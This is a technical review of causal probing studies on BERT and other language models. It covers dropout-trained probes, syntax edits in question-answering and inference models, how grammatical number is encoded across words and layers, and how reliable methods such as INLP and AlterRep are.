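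However, the estimates for the halves may be too high. Even 2.8 nats would require at least 17 equally common depths, and most words in newspaper sentences probably lie within the first ten or so levels. MINE's inequality holds for exact averages, but in practice the averages come from samples. The logarithm of a sample average tends to be too low, and MINE subtracts it, so the estimate tends to be too high. Song and Ermon proved that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the true information, and McAllester and Stratos found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' theorem about how many samples MINE needs.

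A safer check would be to train an ordinary depth probe on each half and compute Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound from the probe's loss on new sentences. If the bounds for the two halves add up to more than the entropy, the halves share information.

Even a reliable positive $R$ would not prove that there are two separate copies, because a single signal spread over all 768 entries could also leave each half with most of the information. This kind of redundancy makes a mismatch between probe and model possible, but the test doesn't show that one occurred. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), which also studied BERT-base, uses "redundant" more broadly, to include neurons that are irrelevant to a task.

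BERT was itself trained with dropout, which may partly explain its redundancy. Because dropout zeroes random entries during training, it favors storing useful information in several places. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* reports that many recent language models omit dropout. Those models may be less redundant, so training probes with dropout may help less with them. Repeating the experiments on two similar models, one trained with dropout and one without, would test this.

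### Depth edits in the masked-word model

For the interventions, Tucker and colleagues trained three-layer depth and distance probes on every layer of each model. They varied the dropout rate from 0 (a standard probe) to 0.9 and trained each probe five times from different random starting points. They edited the embeddings by gradient descent, as they had in 2021, but stopped when the probe's loss fell to a set value. A lower value means a longer edit that matches the chosen parse more closely.

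In the masked-word model, standard probes gave the same pattern as in 2021, with distance edits working and depth edits doing little. Both kinds of edit had much larger effects when the probes were trained with 40% dropout. In both test suites, the effects generally grew with the dropout rate and with longer edits, though depth edits remained weaker than distance edits.

Tucker and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses a depth-based representation of syntax. The larger effects don't establish that, because a word's depth is its distance from the root. A dropout probe has to use everything that helps it predict depth, which may include the parts of the embedding that encode distances. Edits made using the probe could then produce their effects by changing those distances.

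The two parses of a coordination sentence hardly differ in depth, so it would be surprising if depth alone had a large effect on the predicted verb. To separate the effects of depth and distance, one could measure how much a depth edit changes the output of an independent distance probe.

### The question-answering result reversed

The question-answering model gave the most important result, since the 2021 experiments had found no consistent effect with any probe. Tucker and colleagues used three kinds of ambiguous text:

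| Test suite | Example | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | *I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?* | the men and the women, or only the women |
| Relative clause | *I saw the women and the men who were tall. Who was tall?* | the women and the men, or only the men |
| NP/VP | *The girl saw the boy with the telescope. Who had the telescope?* | the girl or the boy |

After edits toward each of the two parses, they compared the probability that the answer starts in the first noun phrase. At layer 2, in the coordination suite, edits using standard distance probes shifted this probability by at most 2%, while those using distance probes with 50% dropout shifted it by about 20%. Standard depth probes similarly gave noisy results, and adding dropout made the effects larger and steadier.

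The size of the reversal depends on the construction. The 2021 study had tested question answering only on relative clauses and phrases like *with the telescope*, and the new effects were smaller for these. But depth probes with any amount of dropout produced larger effects than those without it in all three suites. The evidence that BERT uses syntax to answer questions is therefore strongest for a construction that the earlier null result didn't cover.

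Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a weaker connection between syntax and answers in the other two constructions. World knowledge may also hide some of the effect.

### Longer training, worse parsers and larger edits

The two studies differ in more than dropout. The 2021 question-answering model had 24 layers, while the 2022 model had 12 and was fine-tuned on a different dataset, SQuAD 2.0. Training also ran longer in the 2022 study, for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30. This mattered somewhat, because the small effect of standard distance probes on question answering shrank when Tucker and colleagues stopped at 30 passes.

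These differences could explain why the standard probes did slightly better than in 2021, but not the contrast between 2% and 20%, because the probes in the 2022 study worked on the same model with the same limit on training and differed in their dropout rate.

Better parsing doesn't explain why dropout helped either, because dropout made the distance probes rank distances less accurately and the depth probes worse at finding the root of the tree. This is expected from the two-number example. With dropout switched off, the weights $(0.625, 0.625)$ predict 1.25 when the right answer is 1, while $(0, 1)$ predicts it exactly. A researcher who picked the most accurate probe would have picked one trained without dropout and concluded that the model barely used the parse.

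A more serious concern is that two probes can reach the same loss after edits of very different lengths. In the example, the standard probe moves the embedding a distance of 2, from $(1, 1)$ to $(1, -1)$, whereas the dropout probe moves it about 2.5, to $(-0.8, -0.8)$. Changing more copies tends to take a longer edit, so the dropout probe's edits should be longer if the redundancy argument is right. But the extra length could itself make them more effective. If the standard probe's direction overlaps slightly with the one the model uses, moving the embedding further along it might be enough to change the model's behavior.

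Comparing edits toward opposite parses doesn't rule out edit length as the explanation, since longer edits could strengthen both effects in the right directions. Tucker and colleagues didn't report the lengths. A fairer comparison would continue the standard probe's edits until they were as long as the dropout probe's. If the standard probe relies on a copy of the syntactic information that the model doesn't use, lengthening its edits should make little difference.

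Tucker and colleagues' earlier experiments outside language give a mixed picture of how much dropout helps:

- In the image classifier, adding dropout to the linear probe increased accuracy after editing from 53% to 54%.
- In a driving simulation, one car could not see the other cars nearby. Without edits, 86% of trials ended without a collision. Edits that added the missing information raised the median above 99%, whether the dropout rate was 0 or anything up to 0.8. At 0.9, the figure was 94%.
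- In a game, a "parent" agent had to find a "child" agent while avoiding obstacles. Dropout rates above 0.5 often beat standard probes, but small positive rates seemed to make things worse when the edits covered only one or two time steps.

Tucker and colleagues also found positive redundancy in the driving agents, again using MINE, but a standard probe was almost perfectly effective on them. Redundancy in an embedding therefore doesn't always cause a false negative, and a researcher can't tell from measuring it whether dropout will help.

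### Supplying the correct parse

If a question-answering model uses syntax but sometimes gets it wrong, giving it the correct parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this with 288 prompts such as *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?* The verb's number determines the answer, which is the cabinet with *was* and the keys with *were*. The researchers used a distance probe to edit each sentence's embeddings toward its correct parse, and the model's answers improved. Training the probe with dropout usually increased the gain.

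They made these edits at layer 4, which they chose using a small validation set with different nouns, verbs and adjectives. The best rate of exactly correct answers on that set was 62.5% without dropout and 65.6% with it. Nearly all the validation scores are multiples of 1/64, so the set probably had 64 prompts, which would make the difference two prompts. Standard probes also reached 62.5% at layers 5, 6 and 7. The validation data are therefore weak evidence that layer 4 is special or that dropout helps, and the case for either depends on the larger test set.

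The improvement is more convincing than a shift between two acceptable answers, because only one answer is right here and damage to the embeddings is unlikely to make a model right more often. But the edit itself points strongly to the right answer, since the correct parse links *which was green* directly to *cabinet*. The result shows that later layers can use this link when an edit supplies it, but not how often the model relies on such links without an edit. Edits toward the wrong parse would be a useful control, since they should make the answers worse.

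Very high dropout rates did worse when the edits continued to the lowest probe losses. Tucker and colleagues suspect that these edits produced embeddings outside the range that the model normally processes, but left this for further study. If they are right, the same problem could affect the results on the ambiguous sentences. The largest effects there usually came from high dropout rates and low losses, the settings in which the edits are least likely to be realistic. Further work could test whether the effects remain when the edited embeddings stay as close to natural ones as the natural ones are to each other.

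### Inference models that always answered "entailment"

Two models fine-tuned on natural language inference gave a null result that dropout didn't reverse. They take two sentences and classify whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. One model was trained on MNLI, a large general dataset, and reached 86% accuracy on its test set. The other was trained on both MNLI and HANS, which was designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, and reached 93%.

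One test prompt paired *The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green* with *The keys are green*. The first sentence entails the second if *which are green* describes the keys, but not if it describes the cabinets. Both models predicted "entailment" for every prompt, before and after editing. Edits made with distance probes, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, never moved more than 1% of the probability from one answer to another.

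These models also encode syntax, at least by the redundancy test, in which the inference model's embeddings carried as much information about depth as the question-answering model's. Dropout makes the null result somewhat more informative than one from a standard probe, because a probe trained with dropout is less likely to miss the relevant copy of the syntactic information.

Still, probability is an insensitive measure when a model is almost certain. If an edit lowers the probability of "entailment" from 99.99% to 99%, the log-odds fall by half, from 9.2 to 4.6, yet the change in probability is within the 1% that Tucker and colleagues observed. Reporting the model's raw scores for each answer would reveal such an effect.

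The edit may also have missed some copies of the parse. For the inference and question-answering models, Tucker and colleagues edited only the embeddings of the ambiguous sentence, not those of the other sentence. After a few layers, the other sentence's embeddings already contain information from the ambiguous one, possibly including its parse. Dropout spreads a probe's reliance across the entries of the embeddings it reads, so it can't help the probe find information stored in the embeddings of other words. Such copies could also help explain why edits in early layers typically had more effect.

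Tucker and colleagues then tried to improve the inference models with edits based on correct parses. They used 486 prompts from HANS, such as *The doctor near the actor danced* followed by *The actor danced*. The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, although its words appear there in order. The model trained only on MNLI always answered "entailment" and was right 50% of the time. The model also trained on HANS was right 99% of the time. The edits didn't significantly change either score.

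The MNLI model's failure is more informative than the HANS model's. The MNLI model had plenty of room to improve, so its unchanged score suggests that it doesn't use the parse for this task and may only be checking whether the words overlap. The HANS model was already right on nearly every example, so a correct parse could change few of its answers. A better test for that model is to impose a wrong parse in which *actor* is the subject of *danced*. If the model relies on syntax, it should start to answer "entailment".

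Tucker and colleagues conclude that the inference models may not use syntax causally, and that adding HANS to the training data may not be enough to change that. In a later doctoral thesis, *Using Principles from Cognitive Science to Analyze and Guide Language-Related Neural Networks* (2024), Tucker concluded that "some (but not all)" of the models use representations of syntax. The claim that some models use them has better support than the claim that others do not, because the inference experiments lack a case in which the same edits are known to work.

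## Separate number encodings for nouns, verbs and sentence positions

An edit to one word's embedding can also miss the copy of a property that the model uses, if that copy is in another word's embedding. Grammatical number is useful for studying this problem because the subject and verb both carry it, and a model has to transfer it from one to the other. Experiments on BERT show that nouns and verbs encode number along different directions, and that in the middle layers several words can encode the subject's number at once. One probe is therefore not enough for number in a whole sentence, although a single direction can work well at the position where a model predicts the verb.

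### Removing number from the noun or from the verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) started with a task that a model can't do without using grammatical number. They hid the verb in sentences from Wikipedia and counted BERT as correct if it gave the right form a higher probability than the wrong one, such as *goes* over *go* in *The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies*. BERT does this well, so it must use number somewhere. If editing its representations had no effect at any position, the method would have to be at fault.

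They trained INLP classifiers on four sets of embeddings: subject nouns, visible verbs, hidden verbs, and nouns and verbs mixed together. The classifiers recovered grammatical number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs in every layer. For hidden verbs, they recovered no number information from the initial word vectors but nearly all of it by the middle layers.

Lasri and colleagues then removed number information from one layer at a time, either at the noun or at the gap. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell.

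| Layer edited | Number removed at the noun | Number removed at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 32 | 4 |
| 1–5 | 27–32 | 0–1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points in the initial word vectors and at most 1 point in any later layer. A fall of about 30 points may be close to the largest possible, because a model that no longer has number information can still be right more than half the time by always choosing the singular, which is more common in this dataset.

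Lasri and colleagues tested whether nouns and verbs share a number encoding by swapping the directions they removed. Removing the verb directions from the noun did not harm BERT's predictions, and removing the noun directions from the masked verb had almost no effect. If BERT used the same directions for both, each edit should have harmed its predictions in either place. The swap also serves as a control, since it shows that not every INLP edit damages BERT's predictions.

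The probes' weights fit this result. The noun and verb directions were roughly opposite in the first six layers and nearly perpendicular later. English spelling may explain the early pattern, since a final *-s* usually marks a plural noun but a singular verb. Lasri and colleagues give the example of words like *hit*, which can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

### What a shared probe blurs

The probe trained on the mixture decoded number almost perfectly from both nouns and verbs, so its accuracy did not show that their encodings differ. But the edit based on this probe lowered accuracy only at the noun and had little effect at the gap.

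A two-dimensional example shows how a shared edit can fail. Let $y$ be 1 for singular and $-1$ for plural, and suppose nouns have the embedding $(y, 0)$ and verbs $(0, y)$. A classifier with weights $(1, 1)$ gives both a score of $y$, so the sign of the score always matches the number. Projecting out the direction $(1, 1)$ changes a singular noun from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$ and a singular verb from $(0, 1)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

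If nouns and verbs are equally common in the mixture, singular and plural words now have the same mean embedding. No linear classifier trained on the mixture can beat guessing, so INLP stops. But the shared edit has removed nothing that the model needs. Both entries keep the correct sign at half their original size, so a model that uses the first entry for nouns and the second for verbs would still be right every time, as would a classifier trained only on nouns.

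In this example the edit fails equally for nouns and verbs, but in BERT it worked at the noun. The effect of a shared edit on each kind of word depends on how strongly that kind encodes number and on its share of the mixture. A researcher who used only the mixed probe at the gap would have recorded a false negative.

Newer models also seem to encode noun and verb number separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied Pythia-70M with sparse autoencoders in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. They found features that mark plural nouns at the noun, and different features that promote plural verbs at the last word before the verb. Some noun features were narrower, with one marking plural nouns for people and another marking plural nouns for animate things. Results were similar in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

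Features for the plural also had stronger effects than features for the singular. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plural words and treats singular as the absence of a mark. If so, a counterfactual edit may work better in one direction than in the other. With one of the main plural features, they did find it easier to make a plural subject act as singular than the reverse.

### How number gets from the subject to the verb

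In BERT, removing number information at the noun hurts subject-verb agreement up to layer 8, while removing it at the masked verb hurts agreement from layer 9 onward. Lasri and colleagues conclude that number passes from subject to verb between layers 3 and 8, though they say they can't pinpoint the exact layers.

Before layer 9, removing number information at the gap has little effect on BERT's prediction, even where probes can read number from that position, because later layers can recover it from other words. In the last layers, probes still read number almost perfectly from the noun, but the prediction no longer depends on the information there. In layer 12 this is true by design, since the prediction uses only the gap's final embedding.

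Removing number from layer 8 causes a 4-point drop when the edit is made at the noun and no drop when it is made at the gap. A researcher who edited only that layer, at either position, might conclude that BERT hardly uses number to choose a verb. But layer 8 must encode number somewhere, because the layers above it use that information.

Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between words. Blocking it in any single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped the gap from attending to the noun across layers 6 to 10, accuracy fell by about 10 points, close to the largest drop this kind of block could cause. Stopping every word from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by up to about 40 points, with the largest effect across layers 2 to 8.

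Most of the information therefore reaches the gap through other words. Some of the 40-point loss probably comes from blocking other information about the noun, such as its meaning. But the smaller effect of the direct block is hard to explain unless other words relay number too.

### Reversing number at every position

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tested this by comparing edits to the subject with edits to every word. They used INLP to find $k$ directions of length one, $b_1, \dots, b_k$, and changed an embedding $h$ to

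$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (b_j \cdot h)\, b_j .$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives ordinary INLP removal, and $\alpha = 2$ gives a reflection. Their main results use $k = 8$ and $\alpha = 5$, which turns a score of 0.5 into $-2$. Unlike AlterRep, which gives all the scores the same sign, this edit reverses the sign of each score, so there is no need to specify whether the result should be singular or plural.

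The test sentences came from the AlterRep study and had a relative clause between the subject and a hidden *is* or *are*. Without an edit, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. Accuracy near 50% after an edit would mean the edit had only erased grammatical number. Accuracy near zero would mean BERT was choosing the verb as if the subject had the opposite number.

| Layer edited | Classifiers trained on | Positions edited | Accuracy after the edit |
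|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6, sentences with one cue | subjects | subject only | near 0% |
| 8, all sentences | subjects | subject only | 57.5% |
| 8, all sentences | subjects | every position | 15.4% |
| 10–12, all sentences | subjects | every position | no effect |
| 12, all sentences | main verbs | gap only | near 0% |

The effect of editing only the subject depended on how many words showed its number. In *The author that the teachers admire ___ happy*, only the subject shows it, and reversing the subject's number was enough to reverse the verb's. In *The author that admires the teachers ___ happy*, the verb *admires* also shows that the author is singular. Editing the subject had no effect on such sentences, even when *admires* was edited too. The 57.5% at layer 8 is therefore probably an average over sentences where the edit worked and sentences where it did nothing, rather than a partial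 effect on every sentence.

Hao and Linzen conclude that BERT spreads number over further positions when a sentence has a second cue. That fits the strong effect of editing every position at layer 8. But editing *author* and *admires* together may have failed for another reason. The classifiers had learned number only from subjects, and Lasri and colleagues had found that directions for nouns don't work for verbs, or vice versa, so the edit may have left the number of *admires* unchanged. Using separate directions for the two words would show which explanation is right.

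The same mismatch explains the null result from editing every position in the top layers. Those edits included the gap, but they used directions learned from subjects. When Hao and Linzen trained the classifiers at the main verb's position instead, editing layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

Results were similar across 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights. To check for side effects, Hao and Linzen edited words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions. This did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas editing eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. BERT therefore uses little information from the number directions to predict those words. The check doesn't rule out damage to other information in nouns and verbs, where the scores, and therefore the edits, are likely to be larger.

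Hao and Linzen contrast their large effect with the smaller ones in earlier studies, including AlterRep. They take those smaller effects as a sign that linear encodings were only a minor part of how the models represented the features studied. But AlterRep changed clause membership instead of number, and only at the gap, which might explain part of the difference.

### Copies in other words' embeddings

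Using more INLP classifiers or dropout may reach a redundant copy of the number information in the edited embedding, but they can't reach one in another word's embedding. To reach that copy, the researcher has to edit more positions, using directions that suit the words there.

A stronger edit may not help either. With $\alpha = 5$, the edit already reverses the sign of the subject's scores and makes them four times as large, yet it had no effect. If the later layers simply added the number information from *author* and *admires*, the edited subject should easily have outweighed the verb. The later layers must therefore combine the cues in some other way, or limit how much one extreme embedding can contribute.

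Editing positions one at a time and adding up the effects can also underestimate the total. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found this in a different task, where models piece together a word from several tokens. Corrupting all the intermediate tokens at once did 1.4 times as much harm as the separate corruptions added together for four-token words, and 1.6 times as much for five-token words. When only one token was corrupted, the intact ones partly made up for it.

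Editing every position avoids this problem, but a positive result then no longer shows where the model encodes the property, and editing more embeddings increases the risk of unintended damage. The alternative is to choose a layer where there is only one copy to edit. This can be the subject's embedding in an early layer if the sentence has a single cue, or the gap's embedding in the last layer for any sentence, since the prediction there depends on that embedding alone. Multiple copies within the gap's embedding can still cause a false negative.

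### How much one direction holds

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, measured how much of the information about grammatical number at the predicting position lies along a single direction. They studied GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which predict the next word from the embedding of the last word so far. They found the direction with LEACE and measured the information using the models' own probabilities for singular and plural verbs, rather than training another probe.

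Correlations between number and other features complicate this. Suppose a model predicts only two verbs, *goes* 70% of the time and *walk* 30% of the time. The verb's identity then determines its number, so the part of the embedding that identifies the verb carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. An edit that left no information about number would also have to delete the verb's identity.

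Guerner and colleagues therefore broke the correlation by combining the number part of one embedding with the rest of another, chosen independently. They averaged the model's predictions over many such pairs. These embeddings are deliberately unnatural, so the measurement depends on the model making sensible predictions from them.

By this measure, the single direction held 52% of the number information in GPT-2 Large and 55% in Llama 2. The rest of the embedding held 22% and 24%. Guerner and colleagues could not tell whether some of this remaining information was encoded nonlinearly or LEACE had picked a slightly wrong direction because of the correlations.

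This direction held half the information about number, which was still enough to control the verb form. When Guerner and colleagues replaced only the part of the representation along it with a value taken from singular or plural contexts, both models preferred the requested verb form almost as often as they had originally preferred the correct one. The edit was not perfectly selective, because the direction also held 13% of the other information about the next word in GPT-2 Large and 22% in Llama 2. The method failed for grammatical gender in a small French GPT-2, which the researchers attribute to that model's weakness.

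In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) reports similar control in six models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, one direction in a late layer, at the last word, controlled subject-verb agreement. Reversing that direction after *The key next to the cabinets* lowered the probability of *is* from 51% to 1% and raised the probability of *are* from 6% to 75%.

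Schiffman scored each model by the probability that it favored plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores were 0.81 to 0.93 before any edit and at most 0.09 after reversal. Removing the direction gave 0.10 to 0.24, which is below chance, so the edit can't have removed all number information. The scores probably fell below chance because every prompt paired the subject with another noun of the opposite number, like *cabinets*, and what remained of the embedding seems to have favored that noun. The evidence for one dominant direction is strong, but number information evidently exists outside it.

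These results are compatible with separate encodings for nouns and verbs, because they concern only the position where the model predicts the verb. Being able to change the verb's number by editing a direction also doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction for agreement with the main subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in Pythia-70M that strongly promoted plural verbs when they added it at the last word. In unedited sentences, the feature tracked the number of the noun inside the relative clause, and the model did not use it for agreement with the main subject.

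### Changing the sentence instead

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, changed the sentence and had the model compute new embeddings from it. They worked on Spanish, where articles and adjectives also agree with the noun. Their program changes a noun's number or gender and uses the parse tree to find the other words that must change. For example, changing the noun's gender turns *el programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer") into *la programadora talentosa*.

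This avoids two problems with editing embeddings. The new embeddings are ones the model actually produces for some sentence, and every position changes together, so no unedited word keeps the old value. However, if a prediction changes, the method doesn't show which embedding or direction was responsible.

The changed sentences can also be wrong. A native speaker accepted 73 of 100 sampled changes, with 76% correct for gender and 70% for number. Some grammatical sentences have odd meanings, such as a man giving birth to six babies, but these are useful because they separate gender from the words that usually accompany it. Probes had predicted the noun's gender with over 90% accuracy from an embedding that summarizes the whole sentence. Accuracy dropped to around 60% on data that included the changed sentences, so the probes had relied largely on context.

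Amini and colleagues also compared each noun's embedding before and after the change. In multilingual or Spanish versions of BERT and RoBERTa, one direction accounted for only about 20% of the variation that the change produced but was enough to tell most singular nouns from plural ones. In a Spanish GPT-2, one or two directions accounted for more than half of the variation. The average change was similar for nouns and adjectives but differed more for articles and other determiners, which is further evidence that one direction doesn't work equally well for every part of speech.

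Changed sentences also provide a natural embedding to compare an edited one with, which most causal probing lacks. Amini and colleagues hid a word in the original sentence, added the average effect of changing number to the hidden word's embedding, and compared RoBERTa's predictions with those for the changed sentence. The added vector closed 56% of the gap between the two sets of predictions for nouns and adjectives, and 70% for determiners. For number, a vector made by subtracting the average singular embedding from the average plural one, without pairing any sentences, worked slightly better.

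## Single-probe and multiple-classifier interventions on the same agreement task

Every edit described so far depends on a probe that has learned the right property. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a linear probe can pick up a correlated property even when that property isn't needed for accurate classification, so an edit made with the probe can damage more than the property it targets. To address this objection, Canby and colleagues scored single-probe and multiple-classifier edits on the same task, subject-verb agreement. In BERT, single-probe edits did better in some layers and multiple-classifier edits in others, and one of the largest gaps in scores was between two methods that use the same classifiers.

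### A perfect probe with the wrong direction

A probe will use a correlated property if this makes it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can do so even when the target property alone gives 100% accuracy.

Suppose an embedding has one entry for number and one for animacy, and the data contain four kinds of noun:

| Noun | Embedding |
|---|---|
| singular, animate | $(1, 1)$ |
| singular, inanimate | $(3, -1)$ |
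| plural, inanimate | $(-1, -1)$ |
| plural, animate | $(-3, 1)$ |

Probes with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ both separate singular from plural perfectly. The nearest nouns lie at a distance of 1 from the first probe's boundary, while all four kinds of noun lie at a distance of 1.41 from the second's. Training that maximizes the margin will therefore produce the second probe, which gives animacy as much weight as number. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it runs for long enough.

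This happens whenever the correlated property separates the classes among the points closest to the original boundary, even if it doesn't predict the target anywhere else. In the table, the nouns further from the boundary show the opposite pattern.

Suppose a model uses only the second entry, for a decision that depends on animacy. INLP first projects out $(1, 1)$, which moves both singular animate and plural inanimate nouns to $(0, 0)$, so the model can't tell them apart. A second round removes everything left. The model gets worse at its task, and someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that it had used number.

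Elazar and colleagues' two controls might not catch this mistake. In an embedding with 768 entries, removing two random directions would do almost no harm. If 90% of the nouns were singular animate or plural inanimate, restoring the number label would let a retrained model guess animacy correctly 90% of the time, so the missing label would seem to explain most of the loss.

Kumar and colleagues looked for the same failure in real classifiers. They trained "clean" classifiers on data in which a property never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then removed that property with INLP. One classifier detected whether two sentences contradict each other, and the removed property was the presence of negation words such as *never*. Removal reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, even weakly, but not when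 they were uncorrelated. In two tasks on tweets, where the removed properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

These final accuracies may overstate the danger, because INLP destroys any embedding if it runs for enough rounds. But stopping early can leave the classifier more dependent on the property INLP is meant to remove. In an artificial task where that property was sentence length, changing the length shifted the classifier's predictions by about 25 percentage points by the time its accuracy started to fall, more than before INLP began. The early rounds had mixed length into the features the classifier used.

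None of these properties is syntactic, but the problem extends to larger models. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to detect whether a restaurant review praised the service. In the training data, opinions of the service and the food matched 90% of the time. Among equally accurate probes on Qwen, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on data without the correlation removed most of the systematic effect, though shifts of up to 28% remained in this setting.

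### Scoring an edit with separate probes

Canby and colleagues replied that earlier critics had studied only the removal of a property, not counterfactual edits to it. They also said those critics had tested whether a model could learn to use the property again after fine-tuning, whereas causal probing is used to study what a model already does. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't fit the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier frozen while INLP changed its input.

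Canby and colleagues compared the interventions on Wikipedia sentences with a hidden verb, such as *The boy with the keys ___ the door*, where BERT has to choose between *locks* and *lock*. The edits were meant to target the number of the subject, *boy*, without affecting the number of the noun just before the gap, *keys*. Every edit changed only the embedding at the gap.

Validation probes score the edits but play no part in making them. They were trained on 40% of the sentences and the editing probes on another 40%, with the remaining 20% held out as the test set. Using separate training data makes a validation probe less likely to share an editing probe's accidental quirks.

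They also dropped sentences from the validation probes' training data until the subject's grammatical number was independent of the nearby noun's. Klein's results support this precaution. For the editing probes, they kept the correlation because researchers often can't remove it in practice. The correlation is fairly weak here. In the test set, the nearby noun is singular after about 86% of singular subjects and 71% of plural ones.

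Completeness measures how close the validation probe's output comes to the output that a perfect edit should produce. Let $p$ be the probability that the probe gives to "plural" after the edit. If the edit was meant to make the subject plural, completeness is simply $p$. If it was meant to remove number, the goal is $p = 0.5$, and

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|.$$

Selectivity compares the validation probe's output for the nearby noun before and after the edit. If the probability of "singular" falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$. Both measures are averages over the test sentences.

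Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$. For AlterRep at BERT's last layer,

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S} = \frac{2 \times 1.0000 \times 0.7162}{1.0000 + 0.7162} = 0.835.$$

An edit that changes nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness close to 0. The harmonic mean of the two is close to 0, while their ordinary average would be about 0.5.

### Six interventions at BERT's last layer

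These results come from the February 2025 version of the study. Each method appears at the strength that gave its highest reliability.

| Method | Source of the edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | several linear classifiers | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | one nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | one nonlinear probe | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
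| PGD (many gradient steps) | one nonlinear probe | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | several linear classifiers | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| R-LACE | directions found by adversarial search | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

The gradient edits usually changed the subject's number but also disturbed the number of the nearby noun. INLP and R-LACE mostly preserved the nearby noun's number but often failed to change the subject's. Only AlterRep did well on both measures.

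FGSM was more complete than PGD, although both could change each entry by at most 0.112. PGD takes up to 40 steps to lower the editing probe's loss, while FGSM changes every entry by the full 0.112 in one step. PGD's extra optimization did not carry over to the validation probe. This could be because the later steps partly fit quirks of the editing probe.

The edits also changed BERT's own predictions. Before editing, BERT chose the right verb 98.6% of the time. At most edit strengths, AlterRep made it choose the wrong verb almost every time. The gradient edits could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths above those that gave the best reliability.

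Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits generally had larger effects on accuracy, which they took as support for their measure. But counterfactual edits would tend to have larger effects than removals even if every edit were equally reliable. A perfect counterfactual edit would lower accuracy to zero, but after a perfect removal, BERT could still be right about 70% of the time by always choosing the singular, because about 70% of the subjects are singular.

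### The same classifiers with different edits

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers in this experiment, so the number of classifiers can't explain the 0.37 difference in their reliability. The difference must come from how they edit the embedding or from how the framework evaluates the edit. INLP deletes an embedding's scores along the classifiers' directions, while AlterRep gives those scores the sign of the target value.

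The scoring probably accounts for part of it. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Completeness doesn't depend on whether that value was correct. If INLP had moved every sentence to an embedding for which the probe gave "singular" a probability of 83%, the subject's number would be gone entirely, but completeness would still be about 0.33.

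Even a validation probe that returned the 70% base rate for every erased embedding would score only 0.60. Canby and colleagues argue that 50% is the right goal because neither BERT nor the validation probes train on edited embeddings, so neither should be expected to output the base rate for them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make a probe's confidence a good measure of the remaining information. Reporting how often the validation probe was still correct after erasure would help.

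Removal also has a narrower target range. For a completeness of at least 0.9, removal must bring the probability to between 0.45 and 0.55, while a counterfactual edit can bring it to anything from 0.9 upward. Overshooting therefore lowers completeness for removal but not for a counterfactual edit.

The size of AlterRep's edit is also unclear. Its best strength was $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with 4 in the relative-clause study. If the classifiers' directions had length one, as in that study, $\alpha = 0.1$ would leave each score at a tenth of its original size, and the result would hardly differ from INLP's. It is difficult to see how such a small difference could raise completeness from 0.33 to 1.00. The classifiers' vectors were probably longer than one, which would make the actual edit larger. (The formula in the study's appendix also multiplies each score by the embedding instead of the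 classifier's direction, probably by mistake.)

### Embeddings that match no sentence

Canby and colleagues attribute the low scores of INLP and R-LACE to the fact that these methods remove number information. Replacing *boy* with *boys* produces a real sentence with a plural subject, but no replacement produces a subject without number. The validation probes were trained only on natural embeddings, so their output for an embedding with number erased may mean very little.

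However, some English sentences leave number open. In *The sheep ___ asleep*, the verb could be *was* or *were*, so BERT's embedding at the gap is a natural example of undecided number. Researchers could check whether the validation probes return probabilities near 50% for such embeddings, and whether erased embeddings resemble them.

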